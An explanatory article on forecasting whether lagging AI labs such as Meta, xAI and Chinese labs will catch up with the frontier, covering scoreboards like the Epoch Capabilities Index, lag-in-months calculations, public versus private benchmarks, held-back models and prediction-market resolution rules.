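# Forecasting whether a challenger AI lab will catch up with the leaders

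## The question and the scoreboards

A catch-up forecast estimates how likely an AI lab that has fallen behind is to match or pass the leading labs by a stated date, usually only weeks or months away. A lab here means a company (or a division of one), such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that trains large general-purpose AI models. The *frontier* is the best score that any publicly released model has reached on a named measure by a given date. The *leader* is the lab whose model holds that score. A *challenger* is a lab below the frontier that the forecast is about.

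Meta was a challenger for most of 2026. In February its best model had a *lag* of about 19 months, meaning that the leaders had reached the same level about 19 months earlier. On 2 September Meta released a new model. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, published its test results the same day in *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), under the heading "Meta reaches the frontier". Meta made much the same claim, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

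By the strict definition above, Meta had not caught up. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, or 62 in a version available only to Meta's partners, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. Artificial Analysis (2026) had posted the 66 only the day before; without it, the score to beat would have been 63. The 19-month figure comes from a different scoreboard, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it is not directly comparable with these scores. Meta did improve fast, but how close it came depends on the measure, the version of the model and the date of the comparison.

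### Who wants to know

Much of the demand for these forecasts comes from investors. Meta put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Elon Musk folded his lab xAI into his rocket company SpaceX, which agreed to buy Cursor, an AI coding platform, for $60 billion. Axios reported both sums in *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, and quoted John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, who would not say that either company had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. The research firm SemiAnalysis was more bullish on Meta in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*. It argued that Meta's rate of improvement mattered, not its present position, and thought it very possible that Meta would be better than Google within six months.

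Customers have a more practical interest. Artificial Analysis presents its front page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, as a help in choosing a model and a provider. A business about to build a product on one lab's model would like to know whether a lab with a cheaper model is about to catch up. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per test task, by Artificial Analysis's count, while an OpenAI model with the same score cost $0.95. Such a buyer needs to know when the cheaper model will be good enough, and hardly cares which lab is first.

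Governments ask the same question about countries. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Deciding how long an export restriction needs to hold involves forecasting that gap.

The forecast also matters to people concerned with safety. A leading lab worried about its own next model could test it for longer or train it more slowly. If it also cares who gets there next, it can do this only for about as long as the nearest less careful rival needs to catch up. In the comments under *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a post about a site that tracks such gaps, one reader asked for a way to track developers the reader distrusts, including xAI, against those the reader trusts. Public scores measure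 this gap only roughly, because labs also have unreleased models, including some that, according to Axios, their makers consider too sensitive for the public. A safety-minded leader's real lead may be longer or shorter than the published one.

### Who leads in late 2026

Anthropic leads the Artificial Analysis index, followed by OpenAI and Google, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). The table adds the main challengers. Its October figures come from Artificial Analysis' (2026) article launching the current version of the index. The scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and Muse Wonder come from the firm's November pages on Fable 5.2 and on Meta's cheaper Muse Ember.

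| Lab | Model | Score | Date of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 17 November 2026 |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 17 November 2026 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 27 October 2026 |
| Meta (US) | Muse Wonder | 44 | November 2026 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 27 October 2026 |
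| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 27 October 2026 |

The 44 in Meta's row is for Muse Wonder, a newer model than Muse Spark 1.3, which scored 62 in September. Artificial Analysis has since replaced several of its tests with harder ones, and scores fell for all models. Muse Spark 1.3 now scores 37, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. Wang told Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, that Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full were "true frontier models". The table doesn't include a score for Muse Wonder Full, so it may understate the best Meta can offer, but a gap of 21 points is still large.

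xAI, which Artificial Analysis now lists as SpaceXAI, is missing from the table for want of a recent score. Its Grok 4.6 tied with the public version of Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, yet no Grok model was among the six highest scores that Artificial Analysis listed in late October.

Several of the Chinese labs also release *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

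The order at the top is recent and not very stable. A mid-November snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Google second, but OpenAI took that place within days. The leader also differs between scoreboards, so any claim about who leads needs to name the scoreboard. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, although they found it bad at software engineering.

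### Three scoreboards

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to test AI models. A single benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models as they come to answer nearly everything correctly, and it favors models that specialize in its tasks. Forecasters therefore rely on scoreboards that combine many results into one number.

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of nine tests, with a maximum score of 100. The firm runs the tests itself. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, they fall into four groups that each count for a quarter of the score: knowledge work, coding, science, and a general group that covers factual knowledge and reasoning. One coding test has 132 tasks from real open-source software projects and is scored on whether the person in charge of the project would accept the model's change. Another test has 1,000 very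 hard questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning. The tests are almost entirely in English and in text.

In Artificial Analysis's October results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led overall but came first on only three of the nine tests, while five other models split the remaining six. Muse Wonder Full was best at answering questions about long professional documents, and Kimi K3.1 Pro at working through a computer's command line. A challenger can therefore truthfully announce a first place in a press release even when its average is far behind the leader's. Scores also depend on a model's effort setting, which controls how much work it puts into a problem. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much.

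The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, is closer to an IQ test, a comparison that Epoch AI makes itself. It combines results from many benchmarks, taken from Epoch's own runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. A statistical model uses the overlap in these results to estimate together how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. Two AI models that share no benchmarks can still be placed on the same scale, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results to score a model.

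The resulting score has no unit and no upper limit. Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon", a measure by the research organisation METR of how long a task (in human working time) AI models can finish. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, puts the frontier at 174, compared with 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023, but its page is undated, so the current figure may be higher. Because the same scale covers models from different years, it is the usual basis for converting a gap in points into a lag in months.

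Epoch AI acknowledges that the index's old scores shift slightly whenever new data come in, and that a model that excels in a narrow area may score low. Labs can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, which would make their lag look shorter than it is. A result from the other scoreboard is consistent with this. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to tests with private questions or answers, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader widened from 3 points to 12. The new tests were also harder, though, so privacy may not explain all of the increase.

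Epoch AI publishes each score with a 90% *confidence interval*, a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. OpenAI's o1, which held the record at the end of 2024, scored 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record in March 2025 with 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. Google had probably moved ahead, but the intervals overlap, so its two-point lead did not make this certain. The same caution applies to any challenger whose score is within a point or so of the leader's.

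*Arena*, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, rates models by public vote rather than by exam. People type in a request, see two answers from unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which beating a strong opponent earns more than beating a weak one. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic stood at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek at 1,449 and 1,424. These gaps are small. On the usual chess scale, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means winning about 53 of every 100 votes between them.

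Votes measure what people like, which overlaps with ability but isn't the same, since few voters can check a proof or run a long program before they choose. xAI was second on Arena that spring, but in August Axios still described it as a company that had long been stuck in the second tier. Someone forecasting whether xAI would "catch up" might have considered the question settled or unresolved, depending on which site they checked.

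### What the forecast has to combine

According to the same Axios story, Musk said in August that xAI's next model, Grok 4.7, should arrive in three to four weeks and would "exceed all current models". A *probability forecast* assigns a number between 0 and 100 percent to an event that will clearly have happened, or not, by a given date. If a forecaster gives many events a 30 percent chance, about three in ten of them should happen. To turn Musk's prediction into a probability forecast, a forecaster has to deal with three separate uncertainties.

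One question is how good the challenger's next model will be. Outsiders cannot see that model, so they look at its inputs, which SemiAnalysis sums up as data, talent and compute (the processing power for training). These are rough guides. In a comparison of the labs' prospects, FutureSearch listed Google, xAI and Meta ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic on compute, but in November OpenAI and Anthropic held the top two places on the Artificial Analysis index. Meta also had an enormous stock of chips when Llama 4, the predecessor of its Muse models, disappointed. FutureSearch's talent list, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second, has held up better.

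The forecast also depends on when the model will appear. A lab's public score stays flat between releases, even when work inside the lab is going well, and then jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that the wait for a release ranges from a few weeks to several months, depending on the lab. Artificial Analysis (2026) published its tests of Grok 4.7 on 21 September, five to six weeks after Musk had spoken. Those results would have come too late for a question with a mid-September deadline, however good the model was.

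The last is what the leaders will have released by then. Musk compared Grok 4.7 with "current" models, but the leaders kept releasing new ones. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both came out in the first days of September, and Opus 5.5 took the top spot on the 22nd, one day after the Grok tests. Long leads are rare. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed first on the ECI for about a year from March 2023, but the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted little more than three months. The ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a challenger that needs six months to reach today's best score will probably still be about seven points behind.

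These three depend on one another, so a forecaster can't simply estimate them separately and multiply. A lab that trains its model for another month will probably release a better one, but the leaders get the extra month too. Launches also cluster. Four labs released major models within eight days in July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). If labs time their releases in response to one another, the leader is more likely to raise the score to beat in the same week that a challenger releases its best model.

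## Measuring the gap in points and in months

A catch-up forecast starts from how far behind the challenger is today. Scoreboards give that gap in points, but a forecast with a deadline needs it in months. Converting points to months requires a scale that stays comparable over several years. It also requires choices about how to count the months, which can change the result by months.

### The formula behind the ECI

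The Epoch Capabilities Index borrows its core from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each AI model has a capability C, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has a difficulty D on the same scale, and a slope α. The score to expect from a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

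where e is about 2.718. Plotted against capability, this is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Far above or below that point the curve is nearly flat, and extra capability hardly changes the score.

The slope sets how sharply a benchmark separates models whose ECI is near its difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore good for ranking models near 145 but nearly useless for ranking models near 170.

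The same formula can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model A took only test X, model B took only test Y, and both scored 50%. A third model scored 73% on X and 27% on Y. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the formula places the third model 10 points above the difficulty of X and 10 points below the difficulty of Y. So Y is 20 points harder than X, and B is 20 points more capable than A.

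In practice, a computer solves for all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. The calculation used no release dates, yet the capabilities of the best models rose over time in roughly a straight line. It is reasonable to translate points into months only because of this regularity.

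The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to match would not change the predictions either. Epoch AI therefore had to fix the scores of two models to set the scale.

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the formula. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version that gives better-justified error ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Such probabilities are useful for judging whether a challenger has caught up. The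 switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

The new version does have a weakness in how it handles perfect scores. A perfect score would imply infinite capability, so Epoch AI lowers it to 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. By the formula alone, lowering a perfect ARC-AGI score to 99.9% puts a model about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while lowering it to 99.99% puts the model about 44 points above. The full fit allows for noise, which should reduce the effect, but the choice would matter most for the strongest models.

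### From points to months

Call the frontier score at date s F(s), and the best score that the challenger has publicly reached by date t B(t). The challenger's lag is then

L(t) = t − (the earliest date s at which F(s) ≥ B(t))

The challenger's lag is the time since the release of the first public model that scored at least as high as the challenger's best model does now. The exception is a lab that holds the frontier, which has a lag of zero, because the formula would otherwise count the time since it released its own latest model.

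Meta released Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, on 8 April 2026. Muse Spark scores 154.6 in a table Epoch AI published with its study of how long labs keep the lead. The first model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.7 and came out on 11 December 2025. Meta was therefore 118 days, or just under four months, behind at release.

The confidence interval for Muse Spark's score, 151.1 to 162.4, contains all of GPT-5.2 Pro's interval, 152.2 to 161.4. It also overlaps the intervals of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro (the best public model on that day) and GPT-5 (already eight months old). On these numbers, Meta could have been level with the leader or more than half a year behind.

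Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026 put Muse Spark at 152.6, with an interval from 150.7 to 156.6. The first model to score above 152.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so the estimated lag grows from 3.9 to 4.6 months, although the models themselves had not changed. If the rivals' scores are exactly right, Meta would be about one month behind at the top of the interval and still 4.6 months behind at the bottom. "About four months" is a fair summary, but a forecaster shouldn't rely much on the difference between three months and five.

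Scores for very new models can move further. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October, the scores were 169 and 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, three points equal about two and a half months of progress.

### The sawtooth

Between releases a lab's best score doesn't change, so its lag grows by one month every month. When the lab releases a better model, the lag drops at once. A chart of the lag over time therefore has a sawtooth shape.

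Meta's lag grew for an unusually long time before Muse Spark. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, scores 133.0 in Epoch AI's September data. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that level on 12 September 2024, so Meta was already 6.8 months behind on the day Maverick came out. Meta then released nothing better for a year. By 7 April 2026 the lag had reached 18.8 months, and the release of Muse Spark the next day cut it to 4.6 months.

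A lab can release a better model and still be no closer to the leaders than it was at its last release. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 beat its predecessor by almost two points, but it was 6.9 months behind the leaders when it came out.

The more recent *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed.

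The next table gives the shortest and longest lags of eight labs between spring 2024 and February 2026. It treats the frontier as a straight line that rises by 15 ECI points a year. A lab gets a negative lag when its new model scores above that line.

| Lab | Shortest lag (months) | Longest lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
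| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

Anthropic's best and worst figures both fall in February 2025, the month it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google's both fall in May 2024. Between December and January, DeepSeek went from almost a year behind to less than two months behind. Someone could have made xAI look hopelessly behind by picking April 2025, or nearly caught up by picking July.

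Meta's and Mistral's lags were longest in the last month of the data, so both were still growing when the data ended. Meta's 19.5-month lag depends partly on the straight line. With the September scores and the formula for L(t), its lag in mid-February was about 17 months.

The lag on release day is usually more useful for a forecast than the lag on an ordinary day, because it shows how close the lab can get with a new model. The lag on an ordinary day also includes the time since the last release. If a lab releases a better model every six months and is four months behind on each release day, its lag will average seven months and reach ten just before a launch. Comparing one lab on launch day with another that hasn't released a model for ten months is therefore a poor guide to which is improving faster.

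### Above, below or on the line

A challenger's score almost never exactly matches an earlier frontier model's. In an analysis of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the blogger scaling01 lists three ways to measure the lag anyway: counting from the release of the frontier model that scored just above the challenger, counting from the release of the one just below, or fitting smooth lines to the data and measuring between them. The model above came out later than the one below, so counting from it gives a shorter lag. The formula for L(t) uses the model above, so it tends to understate the challenger's lag.

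The table below applies each method to three releases, using Epoch AI's September scores and its fitted line for the frontier.

| Lag in months at release | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Muse Spark (April 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the next model above | 1.1 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| From the fitted line | 2.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| From the next model below | 4.3 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

The choice changes the gap by only about a month for the 2026 models, because the leading models were improving in small, frequent steps, but by more than three months for DeepSeek-R1. R1 scored between o1-mini (September 2024) and o1 (December 2024), and OpenAI had released nothing better in between.

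Counting from single models can also make the lag change a lot when a score changes slightly. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, scores 128.97, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 128.80. The next model above it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gives a lag of 33 days. If Llama had scored 0.2 points lower, the next model above it would have been GPT-4o and the lag would have been 71 days, which is also the figure Raschka reports for Llama on the other index. The confidence interval for Llama's score is about six points wide, so we can't tell from the data which lag is right.

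scaling01 prefers fitted lines, which favor neither side and also show whether the gap is growing. The blogger admits that a line depends on the chosen curve and hides sudden breaks in the trend. Such a break may have come in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, as Bogaart and colleagues report. Epoch AI's line, which it fitted to models up to June, stood at about 168 that week and would not reach 174 until April 2027. A challenger that had scored 168 on the same day would have had no lag by the line, and yet it would have been six points behind the leader.

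A fitted line is better for judging how fast a lab is improving. But forecasting questions resolve on released models, so a forecaster should count the gap in months from actual models, and record both the one that scored just above the challenger's and the one that scored just below.

### Lag and forward gap

The lag looks backward. The *forward gap* is the time the challenger will still need to reach today's frontier:

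forward gap at t = (the first date on which the challenger's score reaches F(t)) − t

A lag and a forward gap are the same stretch of time seen from opposite ends, but a lag is measured, with all the errors described above, while a forward gap has to be forecast. Raschka finds that a proprietary model had reached DeepSeek-R1's level 130 days before R1 came out, on the day in September 2024 when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Those 130 days were DeepSeek's forward gap in September 2024, when nobody could have known its length, and its lag in January 2025.

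If scores rise steadily, the lag and the time needed to reach today's frontier can both be found by division. A challenger 7 points behind a frontier that rises 14 points a year has a lag of six months. If the challenger improves by 10 points a year, it needs more than eight months to reach today's frontier; at 21 points a year, it needs four. Anyone who treats the lag as the time to catch up is assuming that the challenger improves as fast as the leaders did over the same range of scores. Even at that rate, the challenger would only reach the leaders' current score, which they would have passed by then.

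Kimi K3 shows how far these numbers can differ for a single model. Moonshot announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 16 July 2026 and published its own results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Sol had come out only a week earlier, so it seemed to many people that China had caught up. scaling01 objected to the selection of benchmarks, because 24 of the 35 covered vision or agentic tasks and none covered cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long texts.

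On the Artificial Analysis index of the time, scaling01 estimated K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months by comparing it with the next model above and the next below. On the ECI, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. When scaling01 compared fitted trend lines for the two countries, the gaps rose to 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI. scaling01 trusts the ECI more because agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the other index's weight, and because Artificial Analysis picks the weights by hand, without regard to how hard or informative each benchmark is. These are sound reasons to prefer the ECI as a measure of general ability, but the shorter lag might be the relevant one for a company choosing a coding model.

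The ECI figure was based on a provisional score of 155.5, which scaling01 had calculated from early results. An earlier attempt to convert K3's Artificial Analysis score had given 158.3. In September Epoch AI listed K3 at 157.3, about halfway between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, the two older models scaling01 had used as markers. The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months therefore still held after a revision of almost two points, which is an advantage of reporting a range.

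For the forward gap, scaling01 chose a harder target, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available to selected partners on 7 April 2026. The ECI had no score for it, so scaling01 derived one of 161, with an interval from 158 to 166. If Chinese models kept improving along their common trend line, one of them would match Mythos Preview 11 months after its release. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese lab, gave 8.6 and 8.8 months. These periods start in April, so about five to eight months remained by mid-July.

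The estimates of 11 months for Chinese models as a group and 8.6 months for Moonshot can't both be right, because Moonshot is a Chinese lab and the group cannot arrive later than Moonshot does. The contradiction comes from fitting separate lines to a handful of releases, and it gives a fair idea of how uncertain a forward gap is. The 90% ranges, from 7.1 to 10.6 months for Moonshot and from 8.7 to 14.4 for the group, cover only the uncertainty within each line.

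Moonshot may have reached Mythos Preview's level sooner. On the index that Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Claude Fable 5, whose ECI score is close to the one scaling01 assigned to Mythos Preview. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights just under seven months after Mythos Preview's release. But K3 also looked closer to the frontier on an Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI, so this comparison isn't a clean test of the forecast.

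### Public and private benchmarks

Anyone can download a public benchmark's questions, and sometimes its answers. These can end up in a model's training data by accident, or a lab can tune its model to do well on them. A private benchmark keeps its questions from developers, which makes both less likely.

In spring 2026, researchers measured how far open-weight models trailed closed models (those whose weights aren't public) on nine public and eight private benchmarks. They set a threshold every five percentage points on each benchmark and measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so, which gave about 110 measurements. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. In both groups, the gap had been smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January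 2025 and had widened since.

The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers prepare more for the public tests, whether on purpose or because they filter their training data less carefully. Hosting problems could also contribute. People who run private benchmarks often avoid the Chinese labs' own services to keep their questions secret, and use outside companies to host the models instead. A faulty setup at the host can lower a model's scores, which would exaggerate its lag. Closed models could also have crossed the thresholds too early because of prior exposure to some private tests. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and closed models may have had some exposure to ARC-AGI.

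The data are also imperfect. Many of the older public scores come from the labs themselves, and few benchmarks have scores for every important model. The researchers had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge which timings to keep, and overruled it in several cases. These problems don't look large enough to account for a difference of about four months, but they are a reason not to treat "eight to ten" as precise.

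Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in October support the same conclusion. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, reported an Artificial Analysis score of 55 for it, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. Its 3-point gap with Opus 5.5 grew to 12 when Artificial Analysis switched to harder and mostly private tests.

The gap may be larger still on paid work. Labs learn from business customers what goes wrong in daily use, and the biggest closed labs have the most such customers. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and building data tools. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even on those. Eleven tasks with one attempt each are weak evidence, but they resemble paid work more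 than exam questions do.

A forecaster should therefore check whether the question resolves on a public or a private benchmark. An open-weight challenger might match the leaders on a public benchmark in the spring but not on a private one until the autumn.

### Models that labs hold back

All these lags run from one public release to another. As Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

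Mythos Preview is an example of the delay between internal access and public release. Anthropic's employees had access to a version from 24 February 2026, according to the system card that scaling01 cites. Partners got the model on 7 April, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which scored about the same, on 9 June. The public frontier therefore trailed Anthropic's internal one by at least three and a half months.

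Those months don't affect every challenger's lag. Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.4 Pro, which had been public since March, so its lag is the same with or without Mythos Preview. Including Mythos Preview does change Kimi K3's distance from the real leader, but no scoreboard shows that distance.

An unreleased model also changes the lag in months if it was the first to pass the challenger's score. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it only in April 2025, and Epoch AI's table lists both dates. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored just below o3. Moonshot was therefore 6.7 months behind if the lag is counted from o3's release. The lag was 10.5 months if counted from the announcement, assuming the December version of o3 was already as good as the released one.

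In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 and were holding them back because of legal uncertainty. Both models came out in early September and raised the ECI record by three or four points. The timing is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't prove that the models were ready in July.

Challengers hold models back too. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it to everyone on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart. Between those dates, Google had a model that was 9 points better than its previous one, but its best score on the public record had barely moved. Anyone writing a forecasting question with a deadline of 10 October would have had to specify whether a release to partners counted.

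### Abilities that one number averages away

Using a single score means assuming that a model that is better at one thing is better at everything. Ho and colleagues say this is "of course not the case", but they use a single score anyway because it is simple and fits the data fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explains on average 81% of the variation between models. Its errors differ by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

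Kimi K3 had no lag in some fields. It matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for graphics chips, and people who compared web pages built by different models liked K3's best. But scaling01 reports that on FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months is an average over fields where it led and fields where it was more than half a year behind.

Muse Spark was similarly uneven. Fortune (2026) reported that the model scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, against 92.7% to 94.3% for the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On HealthBench Hard, a test of medical questions, it scored 42.8%, higher than all of them.

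Whether one lab has caught up with another can depend on the field, because the overall leader may trail in some of them. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general ECI and set a record of 170 on its mathematics version, but Lee found that it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167.

For some purposes only one field matters, such as cybersecurity for a government worried about hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the gap on a version of the ECI that covers cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in October was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with a score of 160. That put it between GPT-5.4, which scored 157 and came out in March, and GPT-5.5, which scored 162 and came out in April. By then the top closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these cyber scores come from only a few tests.

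## Writing a question that can be settled

"Will Meta catch up?" can't be answered until someone decides what catching up means, which scores count and when to check them. A forecasting question's *resolution criteria* are the written rules for determining its answer. In 2026, small differences in these criteria reversed the answer more than once, in one case within a week and without any change in the models.

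### Four meanings of "close the gap"

The loosest meaning of "catching up" is coming within a stated margin of the leader. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that SpaceXAI, Moonshot AI, Meta and Z.ai had "all closed to within single digits of #1". Meta's best model scored 51 at the time, nine points less than Claude Fable 5 had scored in June, so Meta would not have caught up if the margin had been five points.

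Catching up can also mean drawing level with the leader, overtaking it, or staying ahead for a period. OpenAI met two of these four definitions on 9 September, when its GPT-6 Astra tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index.

| Meaning | Example of a precise test | OpenAI on 9 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within a margin | At most 2 points behind the best rival | Yes |
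| Level | No points behind the best rival | Yes |
| Ahead | A higher score than any rival | No |
| Ahead for a period | A higher score than any rival for 30 days in a row | No |

On the ECI, Lee put Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1, so OpenAI passed the third test there too. Because scores are rounded, two models that are both listed at 53 can differ by almost a full point.

Each test in the table is harder to pass than the one above it, so it can't have a higher probability. A forecaster who gives a lab a 30% chance of leading on 31 March must give it at least a 30% chance of being within two points that day. The right test depends on who is asking. A company choosing a model mostly needs the first test, while an investor may care more about the last.

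### What the monthly markets ask

Traders on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi bet every month on who has the best AI model. A contract pays $1 if its outcome happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 80 cents implies a chance of roughly 80%. Polymarket's main contract is about companies, and Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* reproduces its rules for June 2026.

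Under those rules, the winner is the company whose model has the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard, regardless of its results on other tests. This can surprise people who follow exam-style benchmarks. In June, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 took the first two places on the Artificial Analysis index. At the end of that month, however, Arena's top model was the older Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026).

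The contract uses scores with *style control* off. Style control is a statistical adjustment that removes the advantage of long or heavily formatted answers. Arena applies it by default, so the default leaderboard differs from the one that settles the bet. According to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, Polymarket also ran a second version of the contract for December 2025 with style control on, and the two could have gone to different companies.

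The model in first place at noon Eastern Time on 30 June wins, even if another model led all month until that morning or takes first place an hour later.

If two companies tie, the one whose name comes first in the alphabet wins. For example, Anthropic would win a tie with Google or OpenAI, and xAI would lose a tie with almost any other company. Polymarket has since made such ties much less likely. According to DeFi Rate, Polymarket's December 2026 rules use Arena's rank first and then the score, including decimals that the site doesn't display. They use alphabetical order only if the scores are still equal.

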